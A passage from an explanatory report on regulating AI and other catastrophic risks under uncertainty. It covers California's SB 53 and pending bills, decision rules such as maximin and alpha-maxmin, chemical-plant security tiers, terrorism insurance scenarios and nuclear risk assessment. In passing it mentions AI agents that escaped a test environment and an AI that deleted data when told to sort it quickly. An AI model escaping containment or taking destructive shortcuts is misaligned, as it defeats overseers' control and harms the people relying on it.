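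The penalties are also small. A fine of one million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can be fined. And because the law punishes companies for breaking their promises, it gives them a reason to make vague ones. A company that promises 200 hours of outside testing breaks the law if it stops at 150, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate" testing.

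As in the EU, more efficient training could leave some of the most capable models below the compute threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they act too late. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules by trusting companies to design their own safeguards and giving the state some means of checking what they say. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that tends to favour light regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because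 AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

This approach suits harms that grow gradually or give some warning. If companies report several cases in which a model nearly helped someone make a weapon, the legislature can tighten the rules before anyone succeeds. It is much less useful if the first serious misuse is itself the catastrophe. The evidence also comes mainly from companies that lose money if it leads to stricter rules.

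### The legal position in December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that California still has no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. One newer state law creates a voluntary class of government-approved auditors, and another will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire one. In September 2026, Governor Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on compulsory independent checks and kill switches. SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, would have required annual audits and a shutdown capability.

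The federal government may yet override the Act. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that President Trump had ordered a crackdown on state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the larger threats are the courts and Congress, which can pass a law that pre-empts SB 53. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

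SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is suing over another California law, arguing that a duty to publish summaries of its training data violates its right to free speech. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that an appeals court could undermine other AI disclosure laws in the same ruling. SB 53 would be vulnerable, since it mostly requires disclosure.

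California used older laws when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the AI agents that escaped a test environment. The heading of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

### Three views on acting without a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They argued that the estimates are only personal judgements, because no past event is similar enough to extrapolate from and no tested theory can be used to calculate the risk. In their view, a government should not limit people's freedom based on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

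They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a government that pays to fix flaws in hospital software protects patients from both human hackers and AI agents. The money is well spent even if nobody can agree on the chance of an AI attack. Resilience helps less against a harm too large to recover from, which is what worries supporters of stricter rules.

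Tokson (2024), a law professor, replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* two weeks before the SB 1047 veto. He argued that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without being able to quantify the risks fully, though he accepted that the uncertainty about AI is greater. He wrote that a majority of AI experts in one survey put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more, and that policymakers should take such a warning seriously even though it is a best guess. He thought regulation might still be wrong if the benefits it blocked were likely to be larger than the harms, but that uncertainty alone was no reason to wait. He called SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

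Tokson also argued that experts can estimate extinction risk by breaking it into parts: whether people build AI that far exceeds human ability, whether its goals conflict with human interests, and whether it then wipes people out. Each part has some precedent. AI already beats people at chess, one system told to sort data quickly deleted the data, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. An analyst can then multiply the three probabilities.

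The precedents barely narrow the range. If reasonable people put each of the three parts anywhere between 10% and 90%, the product lies between 0.1% and 73%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have the stronger argument about the number, but Tokson is more persuasive about what follows from it. Leaving a technology unregulated is also a policy, and it rests on the equally contestable belief that the danger is small.

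Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, starts from the same ignorance but concludes that risk management cannot prevent harms from generative AI that nobody could have known about in advance. Howell thinks risk management suits older software, which follows rules that people wrote. Howell expects some harm to be inevitable while society learns how to use generative AI, and would write rules for specific uses, compensate people who are harmed, and rely more on insurance than on risk management.

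Compensation works well for harm a company can pay for. A firm that must compensate rejected job applicants has a reason to test its recruitment software, and nobody needs to predict the number of errors. But a company worth $20 billion that contributes to a $500 billion disaster could pay at most 4% of the cost, so the threat of liability gives it far too little reason to be careful, and no payment helps those who died. An insurer could cover more, but to set a premium it needs some estimate of the probability that Howell says is missing. Rules for specific uses have the weakness that Grok exposed in the EU's list.

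### Four ways to decide

These positions rest on different rules for making decisions when the probabilities are in doubt. Suppose a new class of AI models will turn out to be either harmless or dangerous, and a regulator must choose whether to impose no rule, require safeguards or ban the models. The invented figures below show the net benefit to society in billions of dollars.

| Option | If harmless | If dangerous | Expected value at a 1% chance of danger | Average of best and worst | Worst case |
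|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | +100 | −1,000 | **+89** | −450 | −1,000 |
| Safeguards | +80 | −50 | +78.7 | **+15** | −50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

A regulator who maximises *expected value*, weighting each outcome by its probability, would choose no rule at a 1% chance of danger, safeguards between about 2.1% and 62%, and a ban above that. Anyone who agrees with Roser that a poor probability is better than none would naturally use this method. But a regulator who cannot tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance cannot use it to choose between no rule and safeguards.

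*Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst case, which here is the ban. It requires no probabilities. Tokson recommends it when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, calls it "a blunt tool", especially when precaution is very expensive. In the table, following maximin means giving up $80 billion of benefit to avoid a possible loss of $50 billion, even if the chance of that loss is one in a million.

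The best-known objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid both action and inaction. A ban could also end in catastrophe if a pandemic arrived that the banned models could have helped to stop, or if a less careful country built them first. Safeguards might fail completely. If each of these cases also cost $1,000 billion, a rule against any option that might end in catastrophe would forbid all three options. Maximin would rank them equal, so the regulator would have no basis for choosing. If the worst case under a ban were $1 billion worse than the others, a regulator using maximin would reject the ban for that reason alone.

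A defender of maximin can reasonably reply that the regulator should ignore far-fetched worst cases, as Tokson's word "nontrivial" implies. But deciding which cases are far-fetched is a rough judgement of probability.

Sunstein supports some forms of precaution, and Farber describes three that he proposed for catastrophic harm. Under the mildest, regulators need only take very unlikely catastrophes into account. Under a stronger version, they add a margin of safety, like an insurance premium, whose size depends on what it costs. Under the strongest, they identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. SB 53 is close to the mildest version, since it makes companies assess catastrophic risks and explain themselves. SB 1047 was closer to the middle one. Farber adds that Sunstein has since endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks, subject to limits.

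*α-maxmin* (alpha-maxmin) is a compromise that gives weight to both extremes:

score = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

Setting α to 1 is the same as using maximin, and setting it to 0 counts only the best case. The averages in the table use an α of 0.5, and safeguards score best. Farber likes the method because politicians and the public can follow it. They have to answer three questions: what is the best outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how pessimistic should we be?

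With only two outcomes, α enters the calculation in the same way as a probability of danger. Safeguards are the best option for any α between about 0.02 and 0.62, the same range as for expected value. With α, however, a regulator has to defend an open choice about how cautious a society wants to be, which elected politicians are entitled to make, rather than a claim about the world that may be wrong. Farber also gives a reason to be more cautious than a best guess would suggest. If two models of a situation disagree completely, the people who built them may not understand it, and the truth may differ from both.

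The research institute RAND developed *robust decision making*, a method of searching for a policy that does acceptably well under many assumptions. Analysts use a computer to test each policy against hundreds to hundreds of thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again.

The strong result for safeguards in the table depends on how well they work. If they only reduced the loss to $500 billion, their average would fall from +15 to −210, and the ban would beat them at an α of 0.5. Learning whether safeguards work would therefore help this regulator more than learning whether the chance of danger is 10% or 30%, because safeguards have the highest expected value at both figures if they work as assumed. It would also be easier, because people can test safeguards directly. Farber cites an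 estimate that early information about climate thresholds could be worth as much as 3% of gross world product, and laws like SB 53 may be most valuable if they produce similar information about AI.

Farber doubts that any one method will prove best in every situation. But the methods lead to different choices less often than their supporters disagree. In this example, a regulator can reject "no rule" without settling on a probability, as long as everyone accepts that the chance of danger is at least 3%. Someone who thinks it is below 2% can reasonably refuse, provided they are also willing to accept the worst case.

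### Legal limits on AI development

Some people now want legal limits on what companies may build, so that regulation doesn't depend on the missing probabilities. Advocacy groups sued several of the largest AI companies in November 2026 to freeze their frontier models (Scripps News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*, 2026). On 7 December, California legislators introduced SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026).

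Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), also published in December, is more cautious. Microsoft wants the law to require governments to test the most advanced models before release. It proposes limits on AI that does AI research by itself, which would tighten as the AI becomes more capable and independent. It calls for an evidence-based conversation about whether to place other dangerous capabilities off-limits. It also wants legislatures to give governments powers in advance, starting with demanding information and further tests and going as far as restricting a developer's access to computing power. Microsoft has a commercial interest here, since it sells AI and a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one.

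A legislature can create such powers without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, just as a city can set up a fire brigade without predicting a fire. Using them is harder, because an official deciding whether to cut off a company's computing power would face the same unreliable estimates as everyone else, with less time to consider them. The law could make this easier by requiring the developer to show that its model is below the limit, instead of the official having to show that it is above. OpenAI applied a similar standard to itself in August 2026, when it paused work because it could not rule out a critical capability.

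Two more of the bills introduced on 7 December would give officials powers of this kind. Under AB 1, state-assigned evaluators would check large developers, and California's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27 would let the same office cap the computing power a company devotes to frontier research and require the company to devote a minimum share to reducing risk. Companies would have to publish monthly figures on how they use their computing power, subject to independent checks.

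Inspectors can measure computing power, so SB 27 would be easier to enforce than a limit on dangerous capabilities. But the office would still have to choose the cap, and so to judge how much danger justifies how much delay. Mowshowitz supports both bills, but writes that a year earlier he would not have endorsed one like SB 27, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI that fully automates its own improvement could be less than a year away. In the table's terms, he now gives more weight to the column for dangerous models.

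A limit in one state also has its own worst case, in which developers elsewhere continue with weaker safeguards. California has unusual influence because many leading AI companies are based there, but Congress could take it away. Newsweek notes that the draft federal law could conflict with some of the proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI development.

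## Security tiers for US chemical plants

From 2007 to 2023, the US government regulated chemical plants under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), based on the harm a terrorist could do with their contents. CFATS sorted plants into four risk tiers and required tighter security in the higher ones. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which ran the programme, had no reliable way to estimate how likely any plant was to be attacked. Unlike the new AI laws, CFATS lasted long enough for auditors to examine how its tiers worked.

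### From a list of chemicals to a tier

According to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. Any site that held at least that much of a chemical had to report it. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane, which could catch fire if released, but only 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon.

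The owner first filled in an online survey about the site's chemicals. If DHS thought the site might be high-risk, it assigned a preliminary tier and required the owner to assess the site's weaknesses. DHS used that assessment to set the final tier. The owner then wrote a security plan, which DHS checked against the site before approving it. Inspectors returned later to see whether the plant was following the plan.

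Each plan had to meet 18 performance standards in areas such as perimeter security, access control and cybersecurity. The standards were stricter for plants in higher tiers, but owners could choose how to meet them. A plant on a large campus, for example, could put barriers around its dangerous chemicals instead of fencing the whole site.

About 40,000 sites reported to DHS, which released roughly nine in ten of them from further duties. By January 2013 it had assigned final tiers to 3,495:

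| Tier | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | 117 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 406 | 11.6% |
| 3 | 1,040 | 29.8% |
| 4 | 1,932 | 55.3% |

### What DHS counted

In *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS)*, DHS defined security risk as a function of three things. Analysts often multiply them:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that somebody attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. If a plant has a 1% chance of being attacked in a year, an attack has a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack would kill 2,000 people, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year.

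GAO found that DHS based most tiers on consequence alone. About 90% of the tiered sites were included because someone might steal their chemicals, and DHS did not estimate threat for these. For the other 10%, where the danger was a release or sabotage, it used five-year-old threat figures for the surrounding metropolitan area. It treated every site as equally vulnerable because owners tended to overstate or understate their weaknesses. It measured consequence only in human casualties, leaving out economic damage. Because DHS did not vary threat or vulnerability among the theft-risk sites, it in effect ranked them by how many people an attack could hurt.

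GAO told DHS to include all three factors. Its case for including economic damage was strong, because DHS's rule said it should count and the US Coast Guard already estimated it for other infrastructure. The case for including vulnerability is weaker. Suppose a successful attack on a plant would kill 10,000 people, and guards cut the chance of success from 50% to 5%. Expected deaths per attempted attack would fall from 5,000 to 500, which might move the plant to a lower tier, where it could dismiss the guards. Basing tiers on consequence avoids this problem, and inspectors can still examine vulnerability when they review the plant's security plan, as DHS intended.

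Even the consequence estimates contained errors. In 2011 DHS found incorrect data in its model of chemical releases. The department lowered the tier of about 250 sites and later dropped about 100 of them from the programme.

A more serious problem was that a tier did little until DHS had approved a plant's security plan. DHS devoted about $442 million to the programme from 2007 to 2012, but had approved only 18 plans by the end of 2012. Another 3,120 were waiting for review, and GAO calculated that clearing them would take seven to nine years at 30 to 40 approvals a month. DHS had at first treated the flexible performance standards as a rigid checklist, and each plan had passed from one specialist to the next. After DHS reorganised the work, the expected wait fell to between 9 and 12 months by 2015.

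### When the attacker can choose another plant

A better estimate of threat would not have fixed the formula. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), Cox objected that the formula does not account for how attackers adapt to what they learn. Threat depends partly on vulnerability, because an attacker may avoid a well-defended site.

Suppose terrorists will attack one of two chemical plants this year. Analysts think there is an 80% chance that they will choose plant A rather than plant B. An attack on either plant has a 50% chance of success, and a successful one would kill 1,000 people at A or 800 at B. The formula gives an expected toll of 400 deaths at A (0.8 × 0.5 × 1,000) and 80 at B (0.2 × 0.5 × 800). The government can afford to cut the chance of success to 10% at A alone, or to 25% at both.

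| Defence | Expected deaths if the threat stays at 80% and 20% | Expected deaths if attackers see the defences and choose the deadlier option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 500 (attack A) |
| Protect A heavily | **160** | 400 (attack B) |
| Protect both lightly | 240 | **250** (attack A) |

If the threat is assumed to be fixed, protecting plant A appears to save 320 lives. If the attackers respond by switching to plant B, it saves only 100. A government that relied on the first estimate would choose the wrong defence, since protecting both plants lightly would save 250.

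Cox instead proposes predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the least harm, as in the last column. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* applies the same idea to national spending, assuming that terrorists will notice any defence large enough to protect a whole country.

Some analysts had defended the formula by arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether the hazard is a terrorist or a failing valve. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker acts on their own knowledge, which may differ from the analyst's. For example, if experts ranked five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker who learned the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender would be ready for them, and that choice would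 make the ranking wrong.

Keeping the analysis secret is not enough, because attackers can do their own research. In another of the paper's examples, an attack on one port has a 60% chance of success and an attack on a second port has a 30% chance. A successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which would save 900,000 of those people there, or protect both lightly, which would save 800,000 at whichever port is attacked. An attacker who knows only the odds would choose the first port. But an attacker who can find out beforehand whether that attack would work has a 40% chance of learning that it would fail, and would then attack the second port instead. Against this attacker, protecting only the first port saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while protecting both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000).

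A defender rarely knows what an attacker can find out. Brown and Cox therefore recommend listing all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender does know, and choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss under the worst of them. This is a form of maximin that considers a range of probabilities instead of ignoring probability.

The method still requires guessing what attackers want and how much they can learn. If attackers are fixated on one plant, or cannot see its defences, a fixed threat figure may be close enough. If better security makes them give up, the fixed figure understates the benefit. Modelling all these responses would be difficult with thousands of plants and several kinds of attacker. SaferAI's models of AI-enabled cybercrime avoid part of this difficulty by holding defences constant. Nuclear regulators avoid estimating the chance of an attack by specifying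 a "design basis threat", an attacking force that plants must be able to repel.

### The National Research Council's review

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), by a committee of outside experts, reached a similar conclusion about DHS as a whole. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organise information about terrorism, but found the product of the three "not an adequate calculation tool". The factors depend on one another, so a choice that changes one affects the others.

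The committee found only DHS's natural-disaster methods adequate for making decisions. Analysts can check flood estimates against past floods, and although these estimates may be uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more, analysts can say roughly how uncertain they are. For terrorism, the committee advised DHS to consider alternatives to fixed probabilities, such as game theory or models that update the estimated threat as attackers' behaviour changes.

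It also criticised DHS for false precision. In an illustration with made-up data for downtown Chicago, DHS scored the area's protection at 52.48 before security improvements and 68.78 afterwards, and described this as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". It was unclear whether this meant 31% fewer deaths, 31% less damage or something else. If each score could be wrong by 20%, the true scores might be 63 before and 55 after, so protection might have worsened.

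These criticisms suggest that GAO's later advice to include every factor was incomplete. A threat estimate adds information only if it reflects something real about attackers, and multiplying a good casualty estimate by a poor threat estimate can make the ranking worse. GAO was right, however, that DHS was inconsistent. DHS left threat out of the theft model partly because it could not predict where a thief would use the chemicals, but included it in the sabotage model, which also assumed an attack at an unknown location.

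### A new method, and the end of the programme

DHS did revise its method. By May 2018, it had addressed or was addressing 39 of the 44 recommendations from a 2013 peer review, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). It changed how it scored all three factors and worked with Sandia National Laboratories on a model of economic losses. It also stopped relying on owners to calculate how far a toxic cloud would spread, after GAO estimated in 2015 that more than 2,700 sites had reported the distance incorrectly.

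The new method moved a large share of the plants. DHS reassessed the sites from October 2016, and by February 2018 it had placed 3,500 in a tier:

| Change under the new method | Sites |
|---|---|
| New to the programme and placed in a tier | 265 |
| Previously assessed but untiered, now in a tier | 889 |
| Moved to a different tier | 1,345 |
| Stayed in the same tier (the remainder) | 1,001 |
| Removed from the tiers | 430 |

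Only 36% of the roughly 2,800 sites that already had a tier kept it. Some moved because they now held different chemicals, but many moved because DHS had changed its calculations. Many chemical plants therefore failed the test of whether all defensible estimates put a site in the same tier, even though DHS had long experience and detailed data about what the plants stored.

It is also unclear how much the programme reduced the danger. By May 2018 inspectors had carried out 3,553 compliance inspections and issued only two orders to correct failings, which DHS attributed to its practice of helping plants to comply. But GAO found that DHS did not measure how much the security measures its inspectors verified had reduced vulnerability. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* reports a DHS figure that plants had increased their security measures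 by almost 60%. That is evidence of effort, but it does not establish how much safer the plants became.

The programme ended because Congress did not renew it in time. The House of Representatives voted 409–1 for a two-year extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage before the Senate left for its summer recess (Axios, 2023). The legal authority expired on 28 July 2023, releasing about 3,300 high-risk plants from the rules. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, now offers voluntary help but can no longer inspect plants or require them to follow their security plans, according to its *CFATS Announcement*. Congress appears not to have revived the programme since, and RFD-TV's *Fertilizer Institute discusses why the CFATS program needs to be reauthorized* shows industry still asking for it back.

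The lapse immediately ended the vetting of staff. Until then, CISA had checked about 9,000 names a month against a terrorist database. CISA estimated that in the first four months after the lapse, plants had to decide without this check whether to give about 36,000 people access to dangerous chemicals or other critical assets. Over the programme's lifetime, vetting had identified more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism.

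The lapse will not easily show whether the tiers worked. By the rule of three, even three years without an attack would be consistent with an average of one attack a year. Plants may also have kept the fences and cameras they had paid for.

The regulated companies largely supported renewing the programme, but some critics wanted it changed. HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* quotes Brian Harrell, a former DHS official, who said that DHS had barely updated the standards since 2007 and that they did too little about cyberattacks, drones and insider threats. When GAO reported in 2018, DHS had not revised its list of 322 chemicals since first publishing it. A fixed list is especially weak against attackers, because they can look for a chemical or method that it leaves out.

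### Pricing an attack without estimating its probability

For terrorism, the US Treasury instead asks insurers what a specific attack would cost, without asking how likely it is. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares the largest losses with insurers. The Treasury added an annual "data call" in 2016 (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of relevant insurers respond.

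An earlier scenario was a car bomb in Atlanta. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash, the buildings affected and how long the cloud service takes to recover.

Suppose 400 of an insurer's customers depend on the cloud provider, each would lose $50,000 a day, and the service is down for five days. The loss is $100 million. If the policies don't cover the first day, the insurer would pay $80 million. The insurer also estimates how much of its loss the government would cover. If the total loss were $600 million and the insurer had to pay the first $100 million plus 20% of the rest, it would pay $200 million and the government $400 million.

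In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion. The government spends only $4 million to $7 million a year running the insurance programme.

In August 2026, Carpenter and colleagues proposed a similar exercise for AI, in which the government would write scenarios of catastrophes and insurers would estimate the losses. This would implement part of *Dark Speculation*, which Carpenter co-wrote, although that paper also proposed that underwriters estimate probabilities. Existing war games about AI produce useful stories but do not usually include systematic estimates of losses. Carpenter and colleagues argue that writing the scenarios would be worthwhile even if the figures were rough, because it would lead people to think about countermeasures.

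They acknowledge that AI catastrophes may be harder to predict than terrorist attacks, and that one failure could set off others around the world. They answer that many of the losses would resemble ones insurers already know. For example, a hospital that loses its computer systems in an attack has much the same costs whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent. They also point out that many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in late 2001, and that a market has since developed. But that market has government support, so its success does not show that insurers could cover AI catastrophes on their own.

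Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to restrain exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. The Treasury's exercise would not do this by itself, because an insurer can price a far-fetched scenario as easily as a likely one, and a precise loss figure may make the far-fetched one seem more credible. Someone would still have to judge which scenarios were plausible enough to include.

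Insured losses can also be much smaller than the harm. If an insurer excludes AI-related damage from its policies, it could accurately report losses close to zero in an AI scenario, however many people were hurt. An AI exercise would therefore need to cover uninsured losses as well, which insurers have less reason to know about.

Even with these limits, loss estimates can show whether insurers have enough money to pay, how much the government might owe and whether too many customers depend on one cloud provider. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Priced scenarios could show how large the shortfall might be. A regulator could also use the estimates to set tiers by potential harm, much as DHS used casualty estimates for chemical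 plants.

An insurer cannot set a fair premium from the tiers, because a premium depends on how often losses occur as well as how large they are. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal database of AI incidents to supply both kinds of data. A $240 billion loss has an expected annual cost of $240 million if its chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, but $24 million if it is 1 in 10,000. A database would help with common failures long before it held enough data to show which of those two probabilities is closer to the truth.

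A loss estimate alone also cannot show whether a safeguard is worth its cost, although it can show how likely the loss would have to be to justify that cost, as in the earlier example of safeguards against a biological attack. When the harm is deliberate, officials would also have to consider which target the attackers would choose instead. A safeguard that prevents the $240 billion loss but diverts the attack to a site where it would cause a $200 billion loss prevents only $40 billion of harm.

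## Nuclear power and accidents too rare to count

Regulators had to decide how safe a nuclear reactor should be before reactors had run long enough to show how often they failed. In 1957, a US government study found that a sudden loss of cooling water could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that nobody "will ever know the exact magnitude of this low probability".

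US regulators therefore relied first on requirements that needed no probability, and added estimates later.

### Accidents a plant must survive

A *design basis accident* is one that a plant must be able to survive, however unlikely it is. The classic example is a complete break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. Nobody has to estimate how often such a pipe would break. The designer must assume that it does, that the plant has also lost power from the grid, and that one important piece of safety equipment has failed. Under the traditional US rule, the designer must then show by calculation that the metal casing around the fuel stays below 2,200°F. The fuel itself melts at about 5,000°F.

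Defence in depth adds protection against accidents that designers did not foresee. If the normal cooling fails, emergency pumps supply water. If the fuel melts anyway, a steel vessel and a containment building stand between it and the public. Even if the building eventually fails, much of the radioactive material will already have settled on surfaces inside, and sprays will have washed more of it out of the air.

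These requirements still depend on judgement. A plant that must survive a flood needs a wall, and whoever chooses its height is deciding which floods are too unlikely to plan for.

### Breaking an accident into parts

By the early 1970s, the government wanted to know how much risk remained in plants that met the rules. About 200 reactor-years of commercial operation had passed without a core melt, an accident in which the fuel overheats and melts. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the rate was probably below 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

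Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a three-year project to calculate the rate instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The study was an early large-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment, the method that Wisakanto and colleagues later adapted to AI.

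The project used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough. Each fails to start 5% of the time, so if the failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time. The system also fails if it has no electricity, which happens 0.75% of the time. The fault tree gives a total of about 1%. If a pipe breaks once in 2,000 years, the event tree then gives

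1/2,000 × 1/100 = 1/200,000 core melts a year

Ten accident sequences, each this likely, would add up to one core melt in 20,000 years. The study estimated the same rate for a real reactor after examining thousands of possible sequences. It said the true rate could be five times higher or lower, from one in 4,000 years to one in 100,000 years.

The executive summary put the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill at least 1,000 people at one in a million a year, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many. The NRC concedes in its history of the project that the summary presented these low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

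### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". They found that the data were often inadequate, some of the statistics were wrong, and the project had not properly accounted for events that disable several safety systems at once.

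One of their examples came from the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a fire in 1975 damaged safety systems. Four valves that kept the reactor's pressure low stopped working after five and a half hours because workers had used them so often that they ran out of compressed air. The Reactor Safety Study treated this as a random failure and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. By the same reasoning, a car that had travelled 250 miles on one full tank would have about a one-in-seven chance of travelling 500 on the next.

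Lewis and colleagues nevertheless thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to compare accidents. The study had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk, but the NRC's research and rules did not yet reflect this. Six months after the review, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the resulting leak and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held and little radiation escaped.

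A rule built around the largest pipe break had drawn attention away from smaller breaks. The study had identified accidents caused by smaller breaks as important, even though its estimate of overall probability was unreliable. Similarly, a model of cybercrime may rank defences correctly even when its estimate of total losses is poor.

The NRC had already withdrawn its support for the executive summary. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the NRC as saying that it did "not regard as reliable" the study's numerical estimate of overall risk. Others thought the study overstated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a contractor's paper, concluded that the study's estimates were most likely 12 times too high, though it agreed that the error bounds were much too narrow.

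### Checking the estimate against the record

Half a century later, there is some evidence to compare with the estimate. The law firm Balch & Bingham (2026) puts operating experience at almost 4,000 reactor-years by the end of 2025, apparently for the United States alone. The worldwide total is roughly 20,000. The table counts severe core melts at commercial power plants and excludes partial melts at a few early gas-cooled and experimental reactors.

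| | Reactor-years | Core melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Core melts recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 4,000 | 0.2 | 1 (Three Mile Island, 1979) |
| World | About 20,000 | 1 | 5 (also Chernobyl, 1986, and three reactors at Fukushima, 2011) |

One melt in 4,000 reactor-years is five times the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000, at the edge of the study's stated range. But a single accident is weak evidence, because even at the estimated rate there would be an 18% chance of at least one melt in that time. The American record is consistent, at the 95% level, with any rate between about 1 in 700 and 1 in 160,000 reactor-years.

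It does count against the contractor's more optimistic view. If the core melt estimate had been 12 times too high, the true rate would have been 1 in 240,000, and the chance of even one core melt in the United States would have been less than 2%.

The worldwide record looks worse for the study, but the comparison is looser because the study covered only two types of American reactor, and Chernobyl had a very different design. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the probability of five or more independent meltdowns would be about 0.4%. But the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. If they count as one accident, the world has had three, and the probability of three or more is about 8%. Whether the record contradicts the estimate therefore depends largely on whether one treats the Fukushima meltdowns as independent.

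Plants have also changed. American reactors have run for roughly 3,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt, but by the rule of three their true rate of core melts could still be as high as one per 1,200 reactor-years.

Engineers can learn more by also studying accidents that nearly happened. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes an NRC project that screened 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 incidents that could have led to severe core damage. The project judged 52 of them significant and ranked Three Mile Island first and the Browns Ferry fire second. This gave engineers far more to study than one core melt, although they still had to estimate how close each incident had come to disaster.

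### Three safeguards and one flood

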